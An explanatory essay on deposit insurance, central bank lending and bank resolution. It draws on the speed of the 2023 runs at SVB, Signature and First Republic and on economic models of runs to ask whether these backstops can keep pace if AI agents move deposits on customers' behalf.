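# Can deposit insurance, central bank lending and bank resolution keep pace with runs driven by AI agents?

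## What is a bank run, and which backstops are meant to stop it?

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once, each partly because they expect the others to. A run can destroy even a bank whose borrowers all pay on time. Banks are vulnerable because customers can withdraw their deposits whenever they like, while the bank keeps only a fraction in cash and puts the rest into loans and bonds that pay back over years. Economists call this maturity mismatch. On most days it does no harm, since only a few customers want their money at the same time.

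The speed of withdrawals matters as well as their size. *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024) points out that a bank losing deposits slowly can look for other funding or sell assets, while fast withdrawals can bring it down before it has arranged either. The paper describes the speed of the 2023 runs as unprecedented. AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a user rather than only give advice, could make runs faster still because they could move a customer's deposits to another bank immediately, without waiting for the customer to read the news.

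Governments have built three main backstops, which are public arrangements to protect depositors or supply money when a bank cannot meet withdrawals. They are deposit insurance, central bank lending and resolution (the legal process for taking over a failing bank). Each has a response time, measured from the start of a run until the backstop takes effect. Much of that time goes to paperwork, valuation and getting the right people to agree.

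### Illiquidity and insolvency

A bank is illiquid when it cannot raise the cash that depositors ask for today, and insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. A run can make an illiquid bank insolvent, as the example of a made-up bank shows.

| What the bank owns | $ million | Where the money came from | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Deposits | 95 |
| Bonds | 40 | Equity (the owners' stake) | 5 |
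| Loans | 50 | | |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Suppose interest rates have risen since the bank bought its bonds. The bonds will still pay back $40 million when they mature, but a buyer today would offer only $34 million for them because newer bonds pay higher interest. The bank cannot sell its loans quickly.

Now depositors ask for $20 million. The bank has only $10 million in cash, so it is illiquid, though its owners' equity is still $5 million. To raise the other $10 million, it sells bonds with a book value of about $11.8 million at 85 cents on the dollar. The bank survives, but the $1.8 million loss reduces its equity to $3.2 million.

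If depositors ask for $44 million instead, the bank has to spend all its cash and sell every bond. It loses $6 million on the sale, which is more than the owners' equity. The bank then has $50 million of loans against $51 million of deposits, so it is insolvent even though no borrower has missed a payment.

The tipping point lies between the two cases. With cash *C*, equity *E* and a discount *d* on bonds sold in a hurry, the bank stays solvent as long as withdrawals do not exceed

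*C* + *E*(1 − *d*)/*d*

provided that it has enough bonds to sell. Here that is 10 + 5 × 0.85/0.15, or about $38.3 million, which is 40% of deposits. A depositor who expects fewer than 40% to leave can safely stay. One who expects more than that does better to get out early, even if they know that the loans are good. This is why the fear of a run can be enough to cause one.

At today's prices, the bank's assets in the example were worth $94 million before anybody withdrew money, which is $1 million less than it owed. The bank was still solvent on its books, and the books would have turned out right if depositors had stayed until the bonds matured without demanding much higher interest. Whether the bank was solvent therefore depends partly on what depositors do, which nobody knows during a run.

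Central banks are supposed to lend to illiquid banks but not to insolvent ones, so they still need a way to tell the two apart. Under the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), a euro-area bank counts as solvent if its reported capital ratios meet the legal minimums, including a leverage ratio (roughly, capital divided by total assets) of 3%. A bank that falls short can still count as solvent if it has a credible prospect of meeting the minimums again, normally within 24 weeks of the end of the quarter the figures cover. The made-up bank, whose books show capital equal to 5% of its assets, would pass the leverage test.

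### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is a promise to repay each depositor, up to a limit, if the bank fails. It weakens the motive to run, because a depositor whose whole balance is under the limit has little to gain by withdrawing before others.

In the United States, deposits are insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Congress created in 1933 after thousands of banks had failed. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor, at each bank, for each category of account ownership, so a person with money at two banks has a separate limit at each. Banks pay for the insurance through quarterly premiums, which are higher for riskier banks.

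Whatever lies above the limit is an uninsured deposit, and its owner can lose money. These are often the accounts of businesses, which may keep far more than $250,000 at one bank to pay wages and suppliers. Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work* puts the uninsured share at about 39% of all US bank deposits on March 31, 2025. If the made-up bank had that share, its uninsured depositors would hold about $37 million, nearly enough to push it over the edge by themselves. (The near match is an accident of the numbers, but it gives an idea of how much running the insurance leaves possible.)

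In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) pays depositors up to a limit set by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA raised the limit from £85,000 to £120,000 on December 1, 2025 (Bank of England, *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000*, 2025). The euro area has no common scheme. Each country runs its own under a 2014 European Union directive, which sets the limit at €100,000 per depositor per bank.

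Deposit insurance is always in force, including on weekends, and nobody has to decide to activate it. But an insurer pays only after the authorities have declared that the bank has failed, and it then needs to know who owns which account. According to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance FAQs*, American depositors usually get their insured money on the next business day, either as a new account at another bank or as a check. Holders of some large accounts, such as those tied to trusts or opened through a broker, may wait longer while staff work out how much the insurance covers. In Britain, the FSCS (2025) typically pays within seven days, and the European directive allows seven working days.

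### Central bank lending

A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere. It asks for collateral, which is assets it may keep or sell if the bank does not repay. The loan is meant to keep the bank from having to sell assets in a hurry.

The made-up bank could pledge its bonds to the central bank instead of selling them. A central bank lends somewhat less than the market value of what it receives. If it lent 95% here, the bank would get $32.3 million, which together with its cash would cover withdrawals of $42.3 million, more than the old tipping point. The bank's only loss would be the interest it owes the central bank. To cover more withdrawals, it would also have to pledge its loans, which take the longest to prepare.

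The American version is the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks against collateral. The twelve regional Reserve Banks operate it, and each sets its own rules and makes its own lending decisions. In *Liquidity resiliency, financial stability, and the role of the Federal Reserve*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticized this arrangement because similar banks with similar collateral may get different answers.

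Before a bank can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, it must sign a set of legal agreements, have its board of directors pass a resolution authorizing borrowing, give its Reserve Bank a list of employees who may request loans, and pledge collateral. Community Banking Connections' *Five Steps to Discount Window Borrowing* (2024), written by Federal Reserve staff, says securities can be pledged the same day once the accounts exist. The Federal Reserve's *General Information* page says same-day pledging is generally feasible only for securities issued by the US Treasury, federal agencies and government-sponsored enterprises.

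Loans to households and firms take much longer to pledge. A bank usually keeps the loan files and pledges the loans through the Fed's Borrower-in-Custody program. In 2024 Community Banking Connections warned that the first application could take up to 30 days, and that a Reserve Bank generally needed up to two more weeks to process the list of loans. From September 2026 the Fed asks for fewer documents and no longer inspects most banks before they enroll, but its rules on eligibility and valuation are unchanged (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Direct* (2026) notice announced in June that banks can also upload their loan lists at any hour, but Reserve Bank staff still have to analyze and approve them.

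On the day a bank borrows from the Fed, an authorized employee requests the loan online or by telephone, stating its amount and length. Some banks' own resolutions require two people to make the request. As of 2024, the online portal took loan requests only during the local Reserve Bank's business hours. The money normally arrives after the close of Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments between banks. A bank that asks in the morning may therefore have to rely on its own cash for the rest of the day.

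Under its *Market Operations Guide*, the Bank of England asks banks to submit requests to its Discount Window Facility by midday and provides the money or government bonds the same day, for up to 30 days at first. A bank that meets the supervisor's basic conditions and has enough eligible collateral can presume that the Bank of England will lend. The Bank of England strongly encourages banks to deliver collateral early, so that its staff can assess and value the assets before a bank needs to borrow against them. A bank with this pre-positioned collateral can borrow as soon as the timetable permits.

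In the euro area, banks have routine access to an overnight facility of the European Central Bank (ECB). A bank in deeper trouble turns to emergency liquidity assistance, which comes from the central bank of its own country. That central bank decides whether to lend, and it bears any loss. The bigger the sum, the more people have a say:

- Above €500 million for one bank or group, the national central bank should inform the ECB's Executive Board before it lends.
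- Above €2 billion, the Executive Board decides whether the ECB's Governing Council should take a position. The council then has 24 hours from the notification to forbid the loan, for which it needs a two-thirds majority.

If waiting for the council's decision would threaten the wider financial system, the ECB allows the national central bank to lend overnight in the meantime. The national central bank can also ask the council in advance to approve all lending up to a ceiling, but it must submit the request at least three business days before the council meets and include a forecast of the borrowing bank's funding gap.

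### Resolution

Deposit insurance and secured central bank loans cannot rescue an insolvent bank. Resolution is for banks that are insolvent or have run out of cash. An authority takes control of the bank and sells it, runs it temporarily or winds it down. This is meant to keep essential services running and impose losses in a legal order, starting with shareholders.

An American bank fails when the state or federal agency that chartered it closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. Ideally a buyer takes over at the same moment, so most of the work comes earlier. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, staff collect data on the bank's loans, deposits and computer systems and put them into a secure online data room, and specialists value a sample of the assets. The FDIC then lists possible buyers, gets their supervisors' approval to invite them, and gives them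 time to examine the books. The possible buyers submit sealed bids, and the FDIC must by law choose the option that costs the insurance fund least.

This process generally takes 90 days or less when a bank is slowly running out of capital, but the FDIC has to move much faster when the cause is a run. Rushing can weaken the bids, because in the FDIC's experience bidders tend to make more and better offers when they have ample time to study a bank. If there is no suitable buyer, the FDIC can set up a temporary "bridge" bank or pay out the insured deposits and sell what is left.

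Uninsured depositors find out only at this stage whether they lose money. Sometimes the buyer takes over all deposits and they lose nothing. Otherwise they share the losses with the FDIC, which takes the place of the insured depositors it has paid. Suppose the made-up bank fails with $51 million of deposits left, and its loans bring in $45 million after costs. That is about 88 cents for each dollar of deposits. The FDIC absorbs the missing 12 cents on insured deposits, and uninsured depositors absorb it on theirs.

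The Bank of England is the resolution authority in the United Kingdom. According to its *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026), it expects to appoint an independent valuer, and it hires financial advisers, opens a data room and holds an auction, with two rounds of bids if time allows and one if not. The authorities must first find that the bank meets four legal conditions for resolution. If public money is at stake, the Treasury must also authorize the step. Officials often speak of the "resolution weekend" because they prefer to do the decisive work while branches and markets are shut.

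For the euro area's largest banks, the Single Resolution Board in Brussels draws up the resolution plan, usually after the ECB has found that the bank is failing or likely to fail. National authorities handle most smaller banks. Under a 2014 EU regulation, the board's plan takes effect only if neither the European Commission nor the Council of the EU objects within 24 hours.

### Before the run or during it

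Banks and authorities could finish some of these steps years before any trouble. A bank's board can authorize borrowing, and a central bank can value the mortgages that would secure a loan. Other steps seem possible only once the trouble has started. A buyer will not make a binding offer for a bank before knowing what is left of it, and no authority can declare a healthy bank to be failing. Whether the backstops can keep pace with a much faster run depends on which steps banks and authorities can complete beforehand and which they must take while the money is leaving.

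| Backstop | Needed in advance | Needed on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | A limit set in law; a fund that banks pay into; clear records of who owns each account | For the promise, nothing. For a payout: the formal failure of the bank, a count of each depositor's insured balance, and a new account or check for each |
| Central bank lending | Signed agreements; a board resolution; a list of authorized staff; collateral that the central bank has already checked and valued | A request in office hours (by midday in London); a decision to lend; an open payment system; in the euro area, up to 24 hours for objections to the largest loans |
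| Resolution | Data ready for buyers; a list of likely bidders; advisers on call; draft legal documents; plans for a bridge bank | A finding that the bank is failing; an up-to-date valuation; bids and a choice between them, or a bridge bank; approval from supervisors and sometimes ministers; the legal transfer |

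## How fast were the runs of 2023?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups and their investors, lost a quarter of its deposits on March 9, 2023. By the next morning, its customers had asked for most of the rest. Signature Bank lost a fifth of its deposits in a few hours on March 10, and First Republic lost more than a third in two business days. These runs were much faster than any other on a large American bank since the Great Depression.

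Researchers mostly agree on how much money was withdrawn in these runs, but not on why it was withdrawn so quickly. Some blame phones and social media, while others blame a small number of very large depositors with a great deal to lose. If technology was the cause, better technology, including AI agents, should make the next run faster. If a few large depositors were the cause, agents would matter mainly by making ordinary depositors behave like them.

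### SVB from March 8 to March 10

The trouble became public on Wednesday, March 8, after the stock market closed. SVB's parent company announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. SVB's bonds, like the made-up bank's, had lost value as interest rates rose.

On Thursday at about 9 a.m. Eastern time, tweets with SVB's stock ticker, SIVB, increased sharply. Tweets with the bank's name did so about two and a half hours later, as Cookson and Schiller (2023) showed in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*. Investors seem to have reacted first, but the later increase came at about 8:30 a.m. in California, so it may partly reflect customers arriving at work. Meanwhile, some venture capitalists were using group chats to tell the companies they had funded to move their money out "as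 fast as possible", according to Fortune (2023).

Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion from SVB by the end of Thursday, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). Spread evenly over ten hours, that is $70 million a minute. The bank expected another $100 billion to leave on Friday, according to a Senate Banking Committee document, which rounds Thursday's withdrawals to $40 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) puts Thursday's withdrawals at 25% of SVB's deposits and those expected on Friday at 62%. SVB tried but failed to borrow enough to meet the withdrawals. Regulators closed it on Friday morning, less than two days after Wednesday's announcement.

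If SVB had opened on Friday and paid everyone who asked, it would have lost 87% of its deposits in two days. The made-up bank, which could survive withdrawals of about 40%, would have survived the same run on Thursday but failed on Friday.

The $100 billion also shows that a run can be faster than the outflow of money suggests. By Friday morning, customers had lined up more than twice as much in withdrawals as the bank had paid out on Thursday. They had already decided to leave, but the overnight break in payments kept their money in the bank for a few more hours.

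### Signature, First Republic and Credit Suisse

The next run was on Signature, a New York bank with many clients in private equity and cryptocurrency. Customers withdrew 20% of its deposits on Friday, March 10, and had scheduled withdrawals of another 9% for Monday, but regulators closed the bank on Sunday. Friday's outflow consisted of only about 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. The FDIC's review of Signature, which the St. Louis Fed draws on, found that the 60 largest depositors had held about 40% of the deposits and the four largest about 15%. A few dozen finance departments could therefore have made most of the withdrawals in a run large enough to bring down the bank.

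The run on First Republic, in San Francisco, lasted one to two weeks, but almost two thirds of the withdrawals came in the first two business days. It is often described as a slower case because the bank survived until May 1. First Republic lost about 14% of its deposits on Friday, March 10, another 23% on Monday, and a further 20% before withdrawals settled down in the week ending March 24. (The FDIC's chairman put the first day at 17%. The 14% figure is the St. Louis Fed's recalculation, which makes it comparable with other banks.) In April the bank disclosed that depositors had withdrawn more than $100 billion, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*, and its share price fell again.

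Credit Suisse lost its deposits slowly. After rumors about its health spread on social media in October 2022, customers withdrew more than a third of their deposits in the last three months of that year. The withdrawals averaged well under 1% per business day, although much of the money left in October. A second wave followed in March 2023, and on March 19 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over the bank. Credit Suisse's customers had the same phones and read the same social media as SVB's, so phones and social media alone cannot be enough to empty a bank in two days.

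### How the speed compares with 1984 and 2008

Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, suffered the worst American run between the Depression and the 2020s. Washington Mutual and Wachovia suffered the largest runs of the 2008 financial crisis. The table uses the St. Louis Fed's figures and daily averages calculated from them.

| Bank | Start of run | Insured share of deposits | Outflow | Average per business day |
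|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 7, 1984 | 15% | 30% in 7 business days | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 8, 2008 | 74% | 10.1% in 12 business days | 0.8% |
| Wachovia | September 15, 2008 | 61% | 4.4% in 15 business days | 0.3% |
| SVB | March 9, 2023 | 6% | 25% in 1 business day | 25% |
| Signature | March 10, 2023 | 10% | 20% in 1 business day | 20% |
| First Republic | March 10, 2023 | 32% | 57% in 5 to 10 business days | 5.7% to 11.4% |

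SVB's deposits left about six times as fast as Continental's and thirty times as fast as Washington Mutual's. These ratios somewhat overstate the difference, because they compare a single day of heavy withdrawals at SVB with averages for the older banks that include calmer days. First Republic stayed open long enough to calculate a similar average, which was between 1.3 and 2.7 times Continental's. The runs of 2023 were therefore faster in each of these comparisons, but how much faster depends on which banks and periods are compared.

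The St. Louis Fed essay makes a good case that the lack of smartphones in 1984 doesn't explain why the run on Continental was slower than those of 2023. By the late 1970s, large companies could already order transfers from their own computer terminals, and in 1977 a wire through the Federal Reserve took only a few minutes. Continental sold its customers software for managing their cash this way. During the run, its lobby was calm while withdrawal orders poured into the wire room. Even in the Depression, most of the money that left banks went by wire.

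After 1984, electronic banking mostly changed by becoming available to more customers. Households and small firms had online banking by 2008 and phone apps later, which the essay estimates sped up withdrawals by several hours, or by a day or two. But households and small firms played a limited part in all these runs, because large companies held most of the uninsured money. At Washington Mutual, where three quarters of deposits were insured, about a third of the uninsured money withdrawn came from accounts of more than $500 million.

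The essay finds a bigger difference in how the depositors were connected. Continental's corporate customers came from many industries, whereas SVB's shared venture capital investors and talked to each other. Silvergate, a smaller Californian bank for cryptocurrency firms, lost 52% of its deposits in late 2022, possibly within a week of the crypto exchange FTX stopping payouts. Its customers could pay each other at any time through the bank's own network, so they could notice when their trading partners stopped doing business there.

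Continental is the most useful comparison because it shared SVB's main weakness, a lack of insured deposits, and its customers could also move money electronically. Yet it lost deposits far more slowly. This suggests that the connections between SVB's customers sped up its run, though the comparison covers only seven runs and the banks differed in many other ways.

The essay may also understate the importance of "a day or two". That is a small part of Continental's ten-day run, but SVB lasted barely one day after its run began. If each of its customers had needed one more day to withdraw, the bank would probably have reached the weekend, when authorities prefer to deal with failing banks.

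### Who took the money out?

*Dissecting Depositor Flight*, by Karyen Chu and nine colleagues (FDIC *Staff Studies*, May 2026), uses the three failed banks' transaction records to track withdrawals day by day. Between March 9 and 14, 2023, SVB and Signature each lost about 50% of their deposits and First Republic lost 47%, Banking Dive reported.

Depositors whose whole balance was under the insurance limit generally stayed. Among the largest depositors, 74% ran at SVB, 65% at Signature and 74% at First Republic. At SVB, this group was the top 0.5% of depositors. In the bottom fifth, only 23% had run by March 17, according to PCBB (2026), a bank that serves community banks.

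On March 6, before the runs, the top half percent of depositors held 39% of deposits at SVB, 62% at Signature and 50% at First Republic, according to figures the blogger veridelisi noted in *Dissecting Depositor Flight*. Their withdrawals alone could have caused the entire outflow at Signature and First Republic, but not at SVB. SVB lost about 50% of its deposits, so at least a fifth of the outflow must have come from other depositors, even if the top half percent withdrew everything.

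Fear of losing uninsured money explains much, but not all, of this. The largest depositors were the most likely to run even after researchers controlled for insurance coverage and account type, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. They also drained operating accounts, used for everyday payments, that were probably insured. Some large depositors ran even though their balances had pass-through insurance, according to an FDIC press release reproduced by Compliance Alliance. This insurance covers money that a firm holds for other people. The $250,000 limit applies to each of those people, so a very large account can be fully insured.

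Depositors may withdraw insured money too, so a run can drain more than a bank's uninsured deposits. A company that moves its savings to another bank has good reason to move its payroll account as well, and insurance does not guarantee that the account will work on the day wages are due.

The outflows continued even after the government promised to cover every deposit at SVB and Signature, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. Signature had lost about 20% of its deposits before it closed on March 12. If it had lost half by March 14, more money left in the two business days after the promise than on the day of the run.

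The study also revises a widely used figure for Signature's uninsured deposits. In 2023 Fortune, using figures from S&P Global, put the uninsured share of deposits at 93.8% for SVB and 89.3% for Signature. The FDIC's researchers found nearly the same share for SVB but nearly three quarters for Signature, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026). Brian Graham of the consulting firm Klaros Group wants the agency to publish all the underlying data. In *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs*, he argues that many brokered deposits, which regulators discourage, may have been among the most stable, though outsiders cannot yet check this.

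### Twenty-two runs in the payments data

Most of the banks that suffered runs in March 2023 survived, and few people noticed the runs. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) identifies them from records of payments between banks, which show depositors moving money out whether or not their bank is publicly traded or later fails. The paper uses transfers over Fedwire and the automated clearing house, a slower system that handles payments such as wages and bills in batches.

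They compared each bank's net payments on a given day with what was normal for that bank:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *x* is the day's net payment, *μ* is the bank's usual average and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the net payment normally varies. A day counted as a run if the net outflow was more than five standard deviations beyond the average. For example, a bank whose inflows and outflows usually cancel out, with a standard deviation of $10 million, would need a net outflow of more than $50 million in one day. If payments followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce such a day about once in 3.5 million days. Extreme days are more common in real payments than on a bell curve, but the test is still strict.

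By this test 22 banks suffered runs. The slides by Cipriani and colleagues show five runs on Friday, March 10, and 19 on the following Monday, so two banks must have had runs on both days. According to an early version of their paper, most of Friday's outflows came after the FDIC had announced SVB's failure. Depositors at other banks thus reacted to the news within hours. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2024) reports that the unusual outflows were over by Tuesday, so the episode lasted two business days.

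The money left in a few large transfers, and there was no comparable increase in small ones. This fits the FDIC's findings, although the payments data cover many more banks and contain no information about deposit insurance.

Weak balance sheets made a run more likely, but many banks with equally weak balance sheets avoided one. The banks that suffered runs were disproportionately publicly traded, which Cipriani and colleagues regard as evidence of coordination. A falling share price is a warning that all depositors can see at once, and each knows that the others can see it too. Publicly traded banks may also have larger corporate customers, which could explain part of the difference.

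The depositors mostly moved their money to the largest banks or out of the banking system. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024), in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023*, found the same movement in confidential deposit data. People moving this money wanted safety more than a better rate. Large banks gained deposits faster than others without paying more interest, even after the economists controlled for differences in uninsured funding and bond losses.

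### Did Twitter make the runs faster?

The best-known evidence that social media contributed to the runs comes from Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*. They compared how much attention banks had received on Twitter before the run with how their share prices moved while SVB was failing. The third of banks with the most attention lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than the others. Losses on bonds and the share of uninsured deposits did not explain the gap. Banks with more attention also lost more uninsured deposits during the first quarter of 2023, and the effect of Twitter was stronger at banks whose balance sheets were already weak.

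In a later version of their paper, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe a large spike in tweets about SVB's problems before it failed, posted by people who appeared to be its depositors. This suggests that some customers were warning each other in public.

Conclusions about speed are harder to draw from this evidence. Share prices move for reasons other than withdrawals, and quarterly deposit figures cannot show whether money left in an hour or a month. Banks that people tweet about may also tend to have customers who would have heard the news anyway. At SVB, some of the most consequential messages went through private group chats, which no Twitter dataset contains. The tweets probably both spread the alarm and reflected alarm that was already spreading by other means, but the data do not show in what proportion.

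### Phones and tweets, or a few large customers?

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in the Fed's review of SVB (Federal Reserve, 2023) that the combination of social media, technology and a concentrated, highly networked group of depositors "may have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs" (quoted in American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?*). The claim became very influential, but the review covers SVB only up to March 8, the day before the run, so it did not test this explanation.

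The behavior of small depositors is evidence against the idea that phones were decisive. Nearly everybody had a phone that could move money. Insured depositors had little reason to run, but many smaller depositors also had uninsured money, and they ran much less often than the largest depositors. If easy withdrawals were enough to cause a run, that gap should be smaller. The largest depositors had also been able to move money electronically for about forty years.

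Losses from rising interest rates better explain which banks got into trouble. They gave depositors a real reason to worry, and the payments data link runs to weak balance sheets. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that New York Fed researchers examined more than 3,000 historical runs and found that weak finances predicted failure better than panic did. But that finding doesn't explain how fast banks fail. SVB's losses had been visible in its accounts for months before the run, so something else must have made so many customers act on the same Thursday.

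The newest official contribution argues against blaming social media for SVB's collapse. In September 2026 Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, presented the first results of an outside review by Starling Trust Sciences (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). The review lists SVB's 94% uninsured deposits among the bank's weaknesses before the run, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026). It blames a "culture of risk aversion" among Fed supervisors rather than online chatter, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

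The preliminary report should not count for much yet because it only reassesses three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Some policy analysts also doubt the firm's independence, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Slow supervision can also explain why a bank was fragile without explaining why depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

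On the whole, the evidence suggests that the runs were fast mainly because the banks had large, connected customers. Communications technology let these customers learn of the danger and agree on a response within hours. Payment technology probably mattered less, since they already had it.

A depositor in a run has to notice the danger, decide to leave and then move the money. Large companies did all three quickly in 2023 because they had finance staff watching their accounts and investors calling to warn them. Most small firms could move their money but lacked that staff and those warnings. At SVB, most of the smallest depositors had still not run by March 17. An AI agent that follows the news about a bank and acts on it could notice the danger and decide to leave on behalf of small firms, which far outnumber large companies.

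## What do models of runs say about speed?

Even if AI agents make runs faster, more banks won't necessarily fail. A bank that can pay everyone who wants to withdraw survives a fast run as well as a slow one, and depositors who are sure of getting their money have no reason to run. Economists have modeled how depositors react to each other since the 1980s. The early models did not include time, but later ones do, and one leads to a simple formula for how long a bank's money lasts.

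### The Diamond–Dybvig model

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model that most later theories of bank runs build on. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with a numerical example.

A hundred people each have $1 to invest. The only investment available is worth $1 if sold early and $2 if held to the end. A quarter of the people will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. Somebody who invests alone therefore ends up with $1 if they need the money early and $2 if they don't. Diamond assumes that people dislike this risk enough to accept a lower average return in exchange for getting more than $1 if they need their money early.

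A bank can offer them that. It collects the $100 and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If 25 people do so, the bank sells $32 of its assets to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which the bank divides among the 75 who waited:

(100 − 25 × 1.28) × 2 / 75 = 1.813

Each of them gets about $1.81. The average payment is $1.68, compared with $1.75 for people investing alone, and the difference is the price of protection against needing money early. (The bank chooses $1.28 because it is the best promise for people whose satisfaction from receiving *c* dollars is 1 − 1/*c*.)

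The weakness of this arrangement is that the bank cannot tell who really needs the money, so the 75 patient depositors may withdraw early too. If a share *f* of all depositors does so, each of those who wait gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as this is more than $1.28. The two payments are equal when 2 − 2.56*f* = 1.28 − 1.28*f*, which gives *f* = 0.72/1.28, or 56.25%.

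| Share withdrawing early | Assets the bank must sell | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $32 | $1.81 |
| 50% | $64 | $1.44 |
| 56.25% | $72 | $1.28 |
| 60% | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 70% | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79% or more | All $100 | Nothing |

A patient depositor should run only if they expect more than 56% of all depositors to withdraw. Since a quarter of depositors withdraw in any case, the bank is in danger once about 42% of the patient ones are likely to withdraw too.

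The same bank, with the same assets, can therefore end up with either of two self-fulfilling outcomes. Only the 25 withdraw if that is what everyone expects, but everyone withdraws if everyone expects a run. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning no depositor could do better by acting differently on their own.

All depositors in this model choose at the same moment, without seeing what the others do, so faster payments would not change any number in the table. A run starts when something changes nearly everybody's expectations at once. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it.

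Diamond also recommends a large lobby or fast tellers because passersby might mistake a line in the street for a run, which implies that faster service makes a bank safer. Electronic payments have done away with the line, but in 2023 customers got much the same information from group chats and falling share prices.

Deposit insurance works in the model by changing what depositors expect. If the government guarantees both payments whatever the others do, patient depositors have no reason to run, and the government never has to pay. A credible threat to suspend withdrawals after the first 25 would also work. The guarantee has to be certain when depositors choose whether to withdraw, but the money behind it can come later. Diamond thinks a law provides this certainty better than central bank lending, which usually depends on officials' decisions. Depositors who doubt that the officials will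 lend may still run.

### What tips depositors into running

Diamond and Dybvig's model cannot predict which of the two outcomes will happen. *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) solved this problem by giving depositors slightly different information. In this version, the bank's assets may turn out to be worthless, which is less likely when the state of the economy, *θ*, is higher. *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody sees. Each depositor instead sees a private signal within *ε* of the true value, which can be thought of as a personal opinion about the bank's prospects.

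When *θ* is very low, even patient depositors withdraw regardless of what others do, because the assets will probably fail. When *θ* is very high, no patient depositor withdraws. In between, each patient depositor's decision depends on what they expect the others to do.

A depositor whose signal is just above the range in which everyone runs knows that others have probably received slightly worse signals and will run, so she runs too. A depositor with a slightly better signal expects depositors like the first to run, so she also runs. Similar reasoning works downward from the range in which nobody runs. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that only one outcome is consistent with both ranges: patient depositors run if their signal is below a threshold and wait if it is above.

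The proof is harder than this sketch because the incentive to run does not always rise with the number of people running. It is greatest when the bank is just about to fail. Beyond that point, depositors gain nothing by waiting, but more runners mean a smaller chance of getting paid.

Suppose the threshold is 0.40, a quarter of depositors need their money early, and signals are off by at most 0.05. At a *θ* of 0.45 or more, only that quarter withdraws. At 0.40, 62.5% do, and at 0.35 or less, everyone does. Most of these runs are still panics, because depositors near the threshold would have stayed if they had expected others to stay. The threshold also rises with the amount the bank promises early withdrawers, which makes a run more likely.

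In this model, too, each depositor decides only once, so it does not represent the speed of withdrawals. But it suggests how better information could make runs more sudden. If signals were off by at most 0.005, the whole change from calm to a full run would happen between 0.405 and 0.395. AI agents that read the same accounts and news might well disagree less than people who rely on rumor. A small piece of bad news could then lead nearly all of them to withdraw together.

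The weight this deserves depends on whether the signals resemble what real depositors know. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), who simulate runs with AI depositors in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, doubt that anyone can measure this well enough. Much of the information in a modern run consists of messages that depositors send because of the run.

### Runs that unfold over time

*Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2012) models a run in which lenders decide one after another. A financial firm borrows from many small lenders, whose loans come due at different times. When a loan comes due, the lender either renews it or takes the money. Everyone can see the value of the firm's assets, which rises and falls at random. A lender who renews has to stay until the new loan comes due, and in the meantime other lenders may leave and bring down the firm.

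Each lender therefore wants to leave before the others do. If the others will leave when the assets fall to 1.2 times the debts, leaving at 1.25 is safer, but then the others have a reason to leave at 1.3. He and Xiong call this a "rat race". The race ends at a single threshold, which can be far above the level at which a lender would leave if the others were certain to stay.

In the 2009 version of the paper, He and Xiong calculated how the threshold depends on how often lenders can leave, assuming that a forced sale would bring in 60% of what the assets are worth. Lenders who can leave once every five years, on average, run when the assets fall below 1.15 times the debts. Those who can leave about once a week run at 1.64 times the debts. When lenders can already leave often, most of the further increase comes from their reactions to one another. Shortening the interval from about five weeks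 to one would raise a lender's threshold by only 0.005 if they assumed that the others would not react, but the threshold rises by 0.05 when all lenders react to one another.

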